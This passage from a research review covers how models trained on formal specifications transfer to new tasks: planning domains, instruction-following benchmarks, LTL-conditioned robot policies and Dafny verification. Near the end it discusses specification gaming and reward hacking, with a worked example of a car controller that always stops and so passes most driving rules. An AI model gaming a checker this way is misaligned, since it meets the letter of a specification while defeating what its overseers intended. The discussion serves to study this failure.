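| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Child-snack | 91 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| Spanner | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Miconic | 95 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Mean of trained domains | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| Rover and Briefcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

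**Renamed symbols.** In this version, codes such as a_0 and p_3 replaced the names of all actions, predicates, objects and types, with new codes for every problem. The share of renamed examples rose gradually from none to all during training, and the test problems also used codes. The mean fell by 11.5 points, which Belcamino and colleagues take as a sign that the model relies on meaningful names.

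When the names in the problems were replaced with meaningless ones that changed from one problem to the next, the model's score on Maintenance fell from 98% to 0%, which accounts for 85% of the total loss. The mean for the other nine domains fell only from 81.2% to 79.3%, so the model cannot have been reciting memorised action names in those domains. It could still have recognised each domain by its structure, because a renamed Ferry file contains the same actions with the same preconditions, and then applied a method specific to that domain. Its score of zero on new domains is consistent with this.

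Nobody has explained the collapse in Maintenance. Belcamino and colleagues point out that their renaming removed both the meaning of the names and the names' consistency across problems. Giving each symbol the same code in every problem would separate the two effects.

**Compact plans.** In this test the training plans had no time stamps, brackets or end marker, so a line such as "00100: (move truck1 depot1 depot2)" became "move truck1 depot1 depot2". A program restored the full format before VAL checked each plan. The mean fell to 72.2%, and the loss was again very uneven. Blocksworld fell from 90% to 4% and Floor-tile from 100% to 73%, while the mean of the other eight domains rose slightly.

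The fall to 4% on Blocksworld after a change of punctuation strongly suggests superficial learning, but some of it could be training instability. Even in the standard format, the model scored 96% after one epoch, 50% after two and 90% after three, and each version was trained only once.

The last version used one epoch of SFT on compact plans, after which 51.9% of its plans were valid. This was followed by one epoch of GRPO with three attempts per problem. A verifier gave a reward of 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for a legal plan that missed the goal, 0 for an unreadable plan, and −0.1 for a plan with an impossible action. The success rate reached 80.1% halfway through the GRPO epoch and was 78.1% at the end.

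After training with rewards from VAL, the model still solved none of the new-domain problems. VAL accepts any sequence of actions that works, which makes memorising a particular one less useful, so there was good reason to hope that the training would help with new domains. But all the rewards came from problems in the ten trained domains, where a separate method for each domain earns full reward, so the training did not favour learning anything more general.

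The verifier-reward model also did poorly in Parking, where it solved 14% of problems, against 62% for the model with three epochs of SFT on compact plans. Belcamino and colleagues say the reward hurt performance, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the verifier-reward model had one epoch of SFT before GRPO. In the standard format, the model solved only 10% of Parking problems after one epoch, so it may never have learned the domain well enough to earn many rewards.

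### What one small model can settle

Belcamino and colleagues describe their result as strong evidence of a gap in their setting, and don't claim that it holds for all fine-tuning. They used one model with 1.7 billion parameters, ten training domains, two test domains and single runs. They suggest that general planning ability might require training on far more domains. The five hundred test problems leave little doubt about the result on Rover and Briefcase, but they cover only two new domains.

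Despite all of these limits, a single case is enough to show that a model can solve over 80% of held-out problems in its trained domains and none in a new one. Studies therefore cannot infer a model's performance in new domains from its results on held-out problems in old ones.

The study also found that, with this model and these domains, replacing most of the SFT with verifier rewards did not produce any valid plans in the new domains. It does not show that verifier rewards never help with transfer, that language models in general learn only surface patterns, or that recipes are the reason the model produced no valid plans. A model this small might lack the capacity to search for a plan in an unfamiliar domain, however it was trained.

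### New constraints in a familiar domain

Studies of instruction following test a smaller change, in which only the specifications are new. The domain stays the same because the model always writes a reply to a user's request. Each specification is a constraint that the prompt places on the reply, such as a word limit or a required keyword, and a short program checks whether the reply meets it.

The usual benchmark, IFEval, has 25 constraint templates. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models too closely on these 25. They built a new benchmark, IFBench, with 300 prompts that combine real user requests with 58 new constraints. At the time, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models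 overfit to a small set of constraints.

The difference in scores is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, because the constraints were deliberately chosen to be difficult. One requires words with odd and even numbers of syllables to alternate. That would be harder for any model than a word limit, whatever its training.

Pyatkin and colleagues' own training runs are more informative. They wrote another 29 constraints for training, called IFTrain, and used GRPO to train several models on these and the IFEval constraints. The three models below already had instruction training, so they have scores from before and after GRPO. All figures are percentages.

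| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (after DPO) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

All three models gained at least as much on the new constraints as on the familiar ones. Tülu's transfer ratio is about 1.7 (19.4/11.1), partly because it had little left to gain on IFEval. The paper is best known for reporting overfitting, but it also contains some of the best evidence that training on some specifications improves compliance with others.

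How new were the new constraints? The lists of training and test constraints overlap more than the description "unseen" suggests:

| Training constraint (IFTrain) | Test constraint (IFBench) |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword at a given position in a given sentence | The same |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more characters |
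| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |
| Start and end the response with the same word | Start and end each paragraph with the same word |

Roughly ten of the 58 test constraints have a relative this close in the training list. Such relatives are most common for the constraints on words, where five of the 13 have one. Tülu also made its largest gain in that group, from 7.0% to 48.1%. If each constraint appears equally often, a model that always satisfied those five and never the other eight would score 38%. Tülu exceeded that, and a model trained from the Qwen2.5 base reached 67.0%, so close relatives probably don't explain the whole gain.

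### Number and variety of training constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the training data to see what improves compliance with new constraints. IFBench prompts contain at most two constraints, but training with up to five or six per prompt gave better results than training with fewer. Qwen2.5-7B Instruct scored 45.9% on single-turn IFBench prompts after training on single-turn data alone, and 54.8% after training on a mixture that included conversations in which the user adds the constraint later.

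Another set of runs used the 29 IFTrain constraints plus between 5 and 25 of the IFEval ones. Training on more IFEval constraints raised IFEval scores but changed IFBench scores much less. Adding constraints to training evidently helps most with those same constraints.

The clearest sign of narrow learning is that a model scored lower when the numbers in its constraints fell outside the range it was trained on. Many constraint templates contain a variable, such as the maximum number of sentences. Pyatkin and colleagues trained one version of the model on limits between 20 and 40 sentences, for example, and tested it on limits between 1 and 20. It consistently scored lower than a version trained on the test range. Both versions trained on the same templates and took the same test, so the difficulty of the constraints cannot explain the difference. Training on a wider range that included the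 test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.

They also left out one category of constraint at a time from the training. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score the most, while leaving out changes of case or detectable formats made hardly any difference. Tülu already satisfied 94.2% of the format constraints before this training, compared with 68.6% of the length constraints, so it had little to learn about formats, and the result doesn't show that a model can learn formatting from other constraints.

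A comparison of training methods also suggests that gains stay inside the trained domains. With the same prompts and starting model, GRPO beat DPO by 10.0 points on the familiar constraints in IFEval (89.7% against 79.7%) but by only 1.3 points on the unfamiliar ones in IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%).

A higher score on familiar constraints did not predict a higher score on new ones. Base models that learned to reason before answering ended up lower than the instruction-trained models on IFEval, which tests familiar constraints, but higher on IFBench, which tests new ones. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, scored 88.2% on IFEval and 54.1% on IFBench, while Tülu 3, which builds on the same base, scored 92.2% and 44.6%. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning for the higher IFBench scores, though the two groups also had different starting points.

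### Constraint types outside the training data

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *VERIF*. Their training set has about 22,000 instructions, with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Programs check the constraints on length, keywords and format, while a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judges those on content and style, so only part of the reward comes from formal specifications.

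With GRPO training, Tülu 3 SFT satisfied every constraint on 84.5% of IFEval prompts, up from 68.4%, and a distilled Qwen model did so on 75.6%, up from 59.9%. All the training data consisted of single exchanges in English, yet Tülu's score on the third turn of multilingual conversations rose from 40.3% to 54.0%.

Peng and colleagues then broke down the IFEval results by constraint type. They plot the scores without stating values, but report that most types improved. There was no gain on "Language", where the model already scored 100%, or on "Startend", which covers how a response must begin or end. Types that also appear in the training data, such as length, keyword and content, improved more than the rest. They conclude that the ability to follow instructions generalises to unseen types.

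That conclusion rests on few constraint types. IFEval has nine categories, and four of them (length, keywords, format and content) match types in the training data. Of the other five, "Language" had no room to improve and "Startend" did not improve. That leaves changes of case, punctuation and combined constraints. Even these may not have been entirely new, because a broad training label like "format" or "style" could cover a request for capital letters.

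Another of their experiments makes a better case for transfer. They trained Tülu with rewards only for content and style, not for constraints that a program can check. Its score on IFEval, where programs check every constraint, still rose from 68.4% to 76.2%. Rewarding only the program-checked constraints gave about the same result, 74.7%. Rewards for content and style therefore improved compliance with program-checked constraints. Rewards for program-checked constraints alone did not help on CFBench, a benchmark with a broad range of constraints, where the model's score fell from 63% to 59%. With both kinds of reward it reached 72%.

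### What each study called new

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Pyatkin and colleagues call a constraint new if its template is missing from the training list, and they judge models mainly by how far their scores fall short on new templates, which is something close to a generalisation gap. Peng and colleagues call a constraint new if its broad type is missing from the training data, and they measure whether the score rises after training. Tülu's results on IFBench show both a wide gap and a large gain after training, so they would also count as generalisation by Peng and colleagues' standard.

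The test constraints differ in difficulty as well. Peng and colleagues used an established benchmark with fairly ordinary constraints, while IFBench contains constraints chosen because models struggled with them. The new types may also have been familiar to the model from earlier training, since Tülu 3 is among the models that Pyatkin and colleagues list as having had synthetic instruction-following data. A direct comparison would require testing the VerIF models on the 58 constraints of IFBench, which Peng and colleagues did not do. (The "IFBench" in their paper is an unrelated benchmark for reward models.)

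### IFBench scores in 2026

IFBench scores have risen a lot since 2025. Grok 4.3 has the highest score, 83.3%, on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a page of independent test results, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. In May 2026 Ai2, the institute that created IFBench, reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 75.9% for GPT-5.5, but only 54.3% to 58.6% for the leading Claude models at the time.

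These scores can't show that models now generalise to new constraints. The constraints, the checking programs and the IFTrain data have been public since 2025, so developers could have trained later models on them or on close variants.

Scores on IFBench suggest that targeted training matters. According to Ai2, models from the same family tend to score similarly, and scores do not follow general ability. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of a broad capabilities index but well down the list on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis says that most laboratories concentrate on coding and tool use, and that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product.

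A controlled experiment partly supports him. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two models with a checker for mathematical answers and then tested them on instruction following. Average success rose by 6.5 and 7.9 points on IFEval, but only by 3.2 and 1.6 points on IFBench. The models also became more consistent in both success and failure, and the share of prompts that a model got right at least once in 32 attempts fell in every case, by 3.7 to 11.4 points.

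Training in the other direction, with GRPO on IFTrain, made the models solve fewer competition mathematics problems for every number of attempts from 4 to 32. Wei and colleagues traced much of this decline to the first few words of the response. Training on output constraints had made the models more likely to start with an answer than with a step-by-step derivation. These results come from one training run per setting, but they show that a habit that raises scores with one checker can lower them with another.

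### Gains inside and outside one generator

Researchers disagree on whether IFBench is outside the training distribution of IFTrain. IFBench's creators present it as an out-of-domain test. But Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, expected training on IFTrain to work well on IFBench, reasoning that IFTrain was designed to mimic IFBench's constraints.

They compared IFTrain with their own training set, LIFT-Train. In LIFT-Train, the model drafts a document from an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. Programs check some constraints, and a language model judges the rest, including whether each section has the required content. The table shows scores out of 100 for Qwen2.5-7B before and after GRPO on each training set. People wrote the instructions in AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which cover a wider range of requirements.

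| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set produced large gains on the benchmark designed alongside it and small changes everywhere else. IFTrain added 16.0 points on IFBench but only 2.8 on LIFT-Bench, and LIFT-Train added 39.9 points on LIFT-Bench but only 0.8 on IFBench. Neither training set helped noticeably on AdvancedIF or ComplexBench, and the changes there are too small to say much more.

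Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found a similar limit in five other model settings. Training on IFEval and IFTrain constraints raised the average IFBench score from 27.0% to 44.9%, but lowered a judge's rating of how well the responses answered the request from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. On three broader benchmarks, the training improved only 14 of 45 scores. ComplexBench divides its requirements into four groups. Scores for formatting, the group closest to the training constraints, rose in four of the five settings, but scores for the other three groups fell in all five.

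Transfer appears much stronger when the new tasks come from the same generator as the training tasks. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on LIFT tasks with outlines and tested it on LIFT tasks without them, where each constraint applies to the whole response. Its score rose from 60.4 to 80.5, about two thirds of the gain from training on both kinds of task. Training only on tasks without outlines gave just under half of the possible gain on tasks with them. The two kinds of task share a source of topics and most of the system that generates their constraints, although they look quite different on the page.

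## The case that transfer comes from building behaviour out of the parts of a specification

A generator builds every task from a limited set of parts, so a model that does well on new tasks from a familiar generator may have learned the parts. Some reinforcement learning researchers design systems to work this way, training them on the parts of specifications and having them assemble behaviour for whole specifications that were not in their training.

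The strongest argument for this approach is that a formal language builds a vast number of tasks from a few parts. LTL has a handful of operators, and every formula combines them with basic propositions such as "the robot is in the green zone". Suppose a room has zones of four colours that never overlap. There are 4 × 2³ = 32 ways to tell a robot to reach one colour while avoiding some, all or none of the other three. Six such instructions in a row allow up to 32⁶ combinations, about a billion. Nobody can train a robot on all of them, but it can practise the 32 instructions thoroughly. If it can carry out each instruction from wherever the last one ended, it can carry them out in any order.

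The argument only works for visible specifications, and something must also divide them into parts. For LTL, an exact algorithm does this.

### From a formula to subgoals

Most systems in this line of work are policies rather than language models. A policy here is a small neural network that receives sensor readings and outputs movements. An LTL-conditioned policy also receives information about the formula it should satisfy.

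Take the instruction "reach a, then b, without touching c on the way", in a grid where each cell holds at most one letter. In LTL it is

$$\neg c \;\mathsf{U}\; (a \wedge (\neg c \;\mathsf{U}\; b))$$

where U means "until" and ∧ means "and". The agent must stay off c until it reaches a, and from then on stay off c until it reaches b.

A standard algorithm converts the formula into an automaton, a state machine that records how much of the instruction the agent has completed. This table gives the next state for each letter, and an empty cell means the state does not change.

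| Current state | Agent reaches a | Agent reaches b | Agent reaches c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: still needs a | 1 | 0 | failed |
| 1: still needs b | 1 | done | failed |

Suppose the agent crosses b, an empty cell, a, another empty cell, and b again. The automaton goes through states 0, 0, 1, 1 and done. The first b doesn't count because it came before a. If the agent had crossed c at any point before the end, the automaton would have moved to "failed" and stayed there.

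A search through the automaton then finds every path to success. Here there is only one, from 0 to 1 to done. Each step on the path gives a subgoal, made up of a letter to reach, which moves the automaton along the path, and letters to avoid, which move it off. The result is:

1. Reach a, avoiding c.
2. Reach b, avoiding c.

If the formula contains an "or", the search finds several paths and the system has to choose between them. Tasks without an end, such as patrolling between a and b forever, need a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run that keeps returning to an accepting state. The system divides these tasks into subgoals in the same way.

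After this conversion, the policy no longer has to interpret "until" or "eventually". It only has to reach one thing while avoiding others.

### Training on one subgoal at a time

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, a system that never trains on a whole formula. In training, the agent gets a random subgoal and moves until it achieves the subgoal, violates it or runs out of time. If it succeeds, it gets a reward of 1 and a new random subgoal, which it pursues from its current position. Touching something forbidden ends the episode.

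Earlier methods typically gave a positive reward for success and a negative one for failure. A policy trained this way can accept some violations in exchange for more successes. Guo and colleagues treat avoidance as a constraint instead, since one violation makes the formula impossible to satisfy. Training estimates the expected reward $V_r$ and, separately, the worst safety signal anywhere on the agent's route:

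$$V_h(s) = \max_t h(s_t)$$

The signal $h$ is 1 in a forbidden place and −1 everywhere else, so $V_h \le 0$ means the whole route is clear. Training maximises $V_r$ subject to that condition wherever a safe route exists.

They also simplify the policy's input. In their environment with coloured zones, the robot has a separate distance sensor (lidar) for each colour. A program gives the policy only two sets of distances, one to the colour the robot should reach and one to the nearest zone of any colour it should avoid. The policy never receives the names of the colours, so reaching blue while avoiding green is the same problem as reaching green while avoiding blue.

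At test time, the system converts the new formula into an automaton, lists the possible next subgoals and picks the one with the highest $V_r - \lambda V_h$, where λ is a learned weight on safety. If the agent takes too long to reach it, the system switches to another. This helps with an instruction such as "reach a place that is both blue and green, or reach magenta" in a room where blue and green don't overlap.

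### Results on unseen formulas

Guo and colleagues tested the system in two simulated environments. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with twelve letters, each placed twice at random. In ZoneEnv, a robot steers continuously among randomly placed zones of four colours. They ran four earlier methods for comparison:

- **LTL2Action** gives the policy an encoding of the formula itself and removes parts as the agent satisfies them.
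- **GCRL-LTL** chooses a sequence of subgoals with a heuristic and pursues them without an explicit safety constraint.
- **DeepLTL** gives the policy the whole sequence of remaining subgoals.
- **RAD-embeddings** gives the policy a pre-trained encoding of the automaton.

The table shows the percentage of runs that satisfied the formula, with the percentage that violated it in brackets. The rest ran out of time. Each column averages results over four formulas, and the "complex" formulas have longer sequences and more things to avoid.

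| Method | Letters, simpler | Letters, complex | Colours, simpler | Colours, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 62 (7) | 24 (20) | 57 (17) | 16 (13) |
| GCRL-LTL | 87 (3) | 65 (11) | 88 (5) | 70 (9) |
| DeepLTL | 87 (0) | 76 (1) | 91 (4) | 87 (3) |
| RAD-embeddings | 90 (4) | 82 (7) | 94 (4) | 70 (0) |
| GenZ-LTL | 98 (0) | 95 (0) | 99 (1) | 98 (1) |

(For LTL2Action on complex colour formulas, the published averages are 12 and 17, which the four individual results do not reproduce.)

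GenZ-LTL lost at most three points on the complex formulas, while LTL2Action lost about 40. LTL2Action receives the complete formula, so access to the specification is not enough for good transfer. LTL2Action's policy has to learn what the temporal operators mean, whereas GenZ-LTL uses an automaton to interpret them.

GenZ-LTL also did well on endless tasks when test episodes were ten times as long as training episodes. On three such tasks with colours, it entered a forbidden zone in 3% to 7% of runs, compared with 13% to 39% for DeepLTL.

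These results support the idea of building behaviour from parts, but little was new to the policy. The conversion algorithm, which works for any LTL formula, handled the new formulas. The policy had trained on similar subgoals, and the simplified input made different colours look alike. The results therefore don't show that a neural network can divide up a specification by itself, as a language model would have to do with a new rule in its prompt.

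Building behaviour from parts also requires the parts to be very reliable, because small failure rates add up over a long sequence. If a policy completed 99% of subgoals and its failures were independent, it would complete about 89% of sequences of twelve subgoals. If it completed 90% of subgoals, it would complete only about 28% of those sequences.

### Short-sightedness

An agent that pursues one subgoal at a time may complete it in a way that makes the next one impossible. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a room that locks when the agent enters. Suppose the agent must reach a and then b, and there is one a inside the room and another outside. A policy given only the subgoal of reaching a may go to the one inside, and the agent then can't get to b.

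Guo and colleagues reply that looking ahead creates its own generalisation problem, because a policy trained on sequences of subgoals can fail on sequences longer than those in training, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. They add that an agent often can't perceive its later subgoals anyway. When they limited the agent's view to half of the environment, GenZ-LTL still had more successes and fewer violations than DeepLTL, which looks ahead. They concede that their system can miss a solution that exists, but an agent allowed to restart in the same surroundings can try different sequences in turn.

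Their replies are reasonable for LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, where completing one subgoal doesn't make another impossible. Jackermeier and colleagues changed ZoneEnv so that all green zones disappear when the agent first enters a purple one. The agent can then satisfy an instruction to visit purple and green in any order only by visiting green first.

GenZ-LTL satisfied this instruction in 51% of runs, about what one would expect if it ignored the consequences when choosing the order. DeepLTL reached 90%, and StructLTL, the new system from Jackermeier and colleagues, reached 95%. On a longer instruction with the same trap, GenZ-LTL reached 13%, DeepLTL 47% and StructLTL 81%.

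StructLTL gives the policy the whole sequence of subgoals. An attention mechanism adjusts the representation of the current subgoal based on the later ones, giving more weight to those that come sooner. The table below shows average success rates in percent, calculated from the published results for individual formulas. The last column shows results from a simulated warehouse.

| Method | Colours, ordinary (5 formulas) | Colours, foresight needed (3) | Warehouse (10) |
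|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59 | 33 | 41 |
| DeepLTL | 92 | 85 | 77 |
| GenZ-LTL | 96 | 55 | 75 |
| StructLTL | 96 | 93 | 93 |

Jackermeier and colleagues plot the violation rates without stating values, but StructLTL's are generally lower than those of the other methods.

On ordinary colour formulas, GenZ-LTL succeeded as often as StructLTL and usually in fewer steps. It did worse than StructLTL when one subgoal could spoil another. In the warehouse, it also ran without its simplified input, which doesn't work there.

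StructLTL also weakens the reply about long sequences. Its policy was trained on sequences of at most two subgoals, yet it kept a high success rate on random formulas with up to twelve and did better than the other methods. A policy can evidently look ahead without being limited to the sequence lengths it was trained on.

### New combinations within a subgoal

Most of these tests put familiar subgoals in a new order. The warehouse can also be used to test new combinations of propositions within a single subgoal. The agent there carries crates and vases between regions, so propositions such as "carrying a crate", "carrying a vase" and "in region A" can be true at once.

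DeepLTL learns a separate representation for each set of propositions that can be true together. It therefore has no built-in way to relate "crate and vase in region A" to "crate and vase". StructLTL first rewrites the acceptable sets as the shortest equivalent logical formula. For example, if the propositions are a, b, c and d, and the acceptable sets are {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}, the formula is "a and not c". The network then builds its representation of the formula from representations of a and c.

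Jackermeier and colleagues trained each method on combinations of at most two propositions and tested it on combinations of three. Each figure is the average success rate, in percent, across three formulas.

| Test | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a crate and a vase in a given place | 73 | 70 | 96 |
| The same, then put both down there | 9 | 56 | 87 |

This is better evidence that a network can combine parts by itself, because no algorithm reduced the three-part combinations to two-part ones. However, the situations were not completely new. An agent told to carry a crate and a vase could do so in any region, so training probably included runs in which all three propositions were true. That may be why DeepLTL did fairly well on the simpler test.

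In another warehouse experiment, replacing StructLTL's formula encoder with either a general-purpose graph network or a network that reads the formula symbol by symbol lowered the success rate. The symbol-by-symbol network made some progress but struggled as the formulas became more complex. This result may not apply to language models, which also read specifications as sequences of symbols but are far larger and extensively pretrained.

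### A proof that safe plans combine

GenZ-LTL and StructLTL do not guarantee that a new combination will be safe. The theorem on chained plans in the 2024 robot study by Yang and colleagues is meant to provide that guarantee.

It applies to safety rules, meaning rules whose violations always show up after a finite number of steps and cannot be repaired. "Never drive towards a pedestrian" is a safety rule, but "Eventually reach the depot" is not, because an agent that has not arrived yet might still get there.

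Take two plans, each represented by an automaton combined with a model of its surroundings, and connect them so that the second starts when the first stops. The theorem states that the combined plan satisfies a safety rule if two conditions hold:

1. Each plan satisfies the rule by itself.
2. The switch is safe: if the rule is unbroken so far, the last state of the first plan and the opening state of the second do not break it.

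Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of plans.

One rule in the study is that if the robot observes a pedestrian, it must not issue a command to move at the next step. A violation therefore takes two consecutive steps, the observation and the command. If both fall within the same plan, that plan would have failed its own check. The only other possibility is that the first plan ends with the observation and the second begins with the command, which condition 2 excludes.

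The published theorem is too broad because it covers every safety rule. The rule "never enter b after a" is a counterexample. One plan visits a and never b, and the other visits b and never a, so each satisfies the rule alone. Even if the switch between them is safe because it happens at an empty spot, running the first plan and then the second breaks the rule. The proof assumes that a plan that is safe by itself is also safe after another plan, which fails when a rule depends on something that happened much earlier.

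The result holds for all seven rules in the study because each concerns a single moment or two consecutive ones. For rules that span more than two moments, the check of the second plan has to start from the state the rule's automaton reached at the end of the first plan. LTL-conditioned policies already track this state.

Within these limits, the theorem extends safety to new tasks without requiring the model to generalise. An engineer can check basic manoeuvres once, such as going straight, turning and making a U-turn, and then chain them into routes that no checker has examined as a whole. Yang and colleagues ran one such route on an outdoor robot without a violation. However, somebody still has to choose the manoeuvres, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the route reaches its destination.

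### Language models on new robots

Yang and colleagues also tested whether their trained language model transferred to other robots. They had fine-tuned the model on 100 verified programs for a wheeled outdoor robot under three driving rules. On separate driving tasks for the same robot, the probability of satisfying the rules rose by more than 50 percent. When they asked the model for programs for an indoor robot and a robot dog, which have different functions and different rules, the probability rose by 30 percent on average.

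The new rules were built much like the old ones. The driving rule forbids the robot to move at the next step if there is a pedestrian, and one of the dog's rules forbids it to navigate at the next step if there is a person. A model that had learned to check conditions immediately before acting could satisfy both. This suggests that the model learned a reusable pattern, though the evidence is weak, with one task per robot and 20 programs per task. The dog provides clearer evidence than the indoor robot, because the study is inconsistent about whether the indoor robot's rule was part of the training.

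Fine-tuning may not be necessary for this. On the driving tasks, putting one worked example in the prompt improved the original model about as much as fine-tuning did.

### Composed programs in Dafny

Software verification is a harder test of combination. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to write specifications for existing code in Dafny. These specifications include preconditions (what the code requires of its inputs) and postconditions (what it guarantees about its results).

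Pieces of code that verify separately can fail to verify together. Suppose a method always returns a number of at least 2, but its postcondition guarantees only that the result is not negative. Another method requires an input of at least 1. Both methods verify on their own, but a program that passes the first method's result to the second does not, because Dafny checks a call using only the called method's specification, not its code. To make the whole program verify, the model has to write a stronger postcondition for the first method, one that guarantees the input the second requires.

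Yan and colleagues report a dataset of 20,000 Dafny functions. Existing Dafny code yielded only about 1,200 usable examples, so most of the data came from an automatic pipeline that translated Python programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the specifications, and the pipeline used the verifier's error messages to repair failures, for up to ten rounds. The models were trained with supervised fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning using feedback from the verifier. None of the training data contained explanations in English, because the aim was to minimize human work.

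The in-domain test used programs that resemble the training data and usually need only one or two functions. The other test, DafnyComp, used programs that chain together functions from separate LeetCode problems (short programming exercises). A language model proposed the structure of the chains, and another automatic pipeline translated the results into Dafny.

After supervised fine-tuning, even the smallest model could write valid Dafny that passed the verifier, and it did better than the much larger proprietary models of the time. Reinforcement learning improved the results further and helped the models generalise better to composed programs. On DafnyComp, they outperformed all the baselines in the study.

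A very weak specification can easily pass the verifier, so Yan and colleagues also measured the share of a model's specifications that were stronger than the reference ones. This share grew with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the models were not just copying the style of Claude's specifications.

This result does not necessarily contradict Belcamino and colleagues' finding that verifier rewards produced no valid plans in new planning domains, because "new domain" has a different meaning in each study. DafnyComp programs use the same language, verifier and kinds of condition as the training programs, so they are closer to new tasks in a familiar domain. In the planning study, Rover has actions and goals that were absent from training.

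DafnyComp also changes several things at once. Its programs chain functions together, come from a different source and use only functions above a certain level of complexity. Any of these could cause a low score, and a gain could come from getting better at complex functions rather than at combining them. Testing the models on the same functions one by one would separate the effect of combining functions from the other two.

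### New propositions, new dynamics and indivisible rules

Building behaviour from parts works when the parts are familiar. Guo and colleagues tested whether it also works with unfamiliar parts by adding colours that were not in the training. On one set of formulas, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 96% of runs with the original four colours and in 91% to 94% with six, eight and ten. Violations stayed at 2% to 3%. The other methods fail even if red replaces blue, because they have a fixed code for each colour.

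But new colours are an easy case, because the robot detects red with the same kind of sensor as blue, and the policy receives only "reach" and "avoid". A rule about the robot's speed or heading would need a different kind of sensor reading. Guo and colleagues describe transfer to such propositions as an open problem. They suspect that generalising to new LTL tasks is hard mainly because of the number of ways propositions can combine, not because of the structure of the formulas.

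New dynamics are also a problem, because a formula specifies what to reach but not how to move. Guo and colleagues trained GenZ-LTL and DeepLTL on a four-legged robot in place of the simple one. GenZ-LTL satisfied 95% of the simpler formulas and 93% of the complex ones, while DeepLTL satisfied 9% and 0%. Because both methods were trained on the new body, the experiment did not test whether skill transfers between bodies. They attribute the gap to GenZ-LTL's explicit safety constraint. A headfirst fall ends the episode, and DeepLTL, which only received a negative reward for falling, had trouble learning to walk. In a milder test with the original robot, they made the zones larger or more numerous. Every method got worse, but GenZ-LTL remained the best.

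Some rules cannot be divided into subgoals that an agent can pursue independently. The disappearing green zones are one example, though looking ahead solves most of that problem. A limit on total energy use would be another. The agent could complete every subgoal sensibly and still exceed the limit, because how much energy it can use on one subgoal depends on how much the others will require.

Both GenZ-LTL and StructLTL also assume that a program correctly detects which propositions are true at every moment. A simulator can supply this information, but a real robot has to work it out from cameras and other sensors. If it mistakes a red zone for a green one, the automaton will move to the wrong state and the policy will pursue the wrong subgoal. Jackermeier and colleagues call this dependence a limitation and suggest learning the detector together with the policy or using a pre-trained one.

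## Whether passing the checker on held-out tasks shows the intended behaviour

The studies described so far treat a higher satisfaction rate on new tasks as evidence of transfer. This inference holds only if passing requires the behaviour the rule writer wanted. If there is an easier way to pass, the model may learn that instead, and the easier way may work on new tasks too.

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a specification without doing what its author intended. Researchers also call it reward hacking when it earns a model reward in training. Held-out tests are poor at detecting it because held-out tasks usually share their rules with the training tasks, or at least the process that produced the rules, so any weakness exists in both sets. If a model learns to exploit that weakness, its satisfaction rate rises on both sets, the generalisation gap stays small, and the transfer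 ratio is close to one, just as if it had learned the intended skill.

### A car that never moves

The fifteen driving rules of Yang and colleagues show how much a checker can accept. Imagine a controller with one instruction, which is to stop and stay stopped. Working through the rules by hand gives these results:

| Rule | Content | A car that always stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If there is a pedestrian, stop at some point | passes |
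| 2 | No left turn with an oncoming car and no green arrow | passes |
| 3 | No going straight unless the light is green | passes |
| 4 | At a stop sign, stop at some point | passes |
| 5 | No right turn with a car from the left or a pedestrian at the right | passes |
| 6 | Always do one of the four actions | passes |
| 7 | If a light or arrow turns green, move at some point | fails |
| 8 | If the light is not green, stop at some point | passes |
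| 9 | No turn in either direction with a car from the left | passes |
| 10 | At a green light, move at some point | fails |
| 11 | No right turn without a green light if a car comes from the left | passes |
| 12 | No left turn without a green arrow if any car approaches | passes |
| 13 | At a stop sign with no car from either side, move at some point | fails |
| 14 | No going straight with a pedestrian in front | passes |
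| 15 | No right turn at a stop sign with a car from the left | passes |

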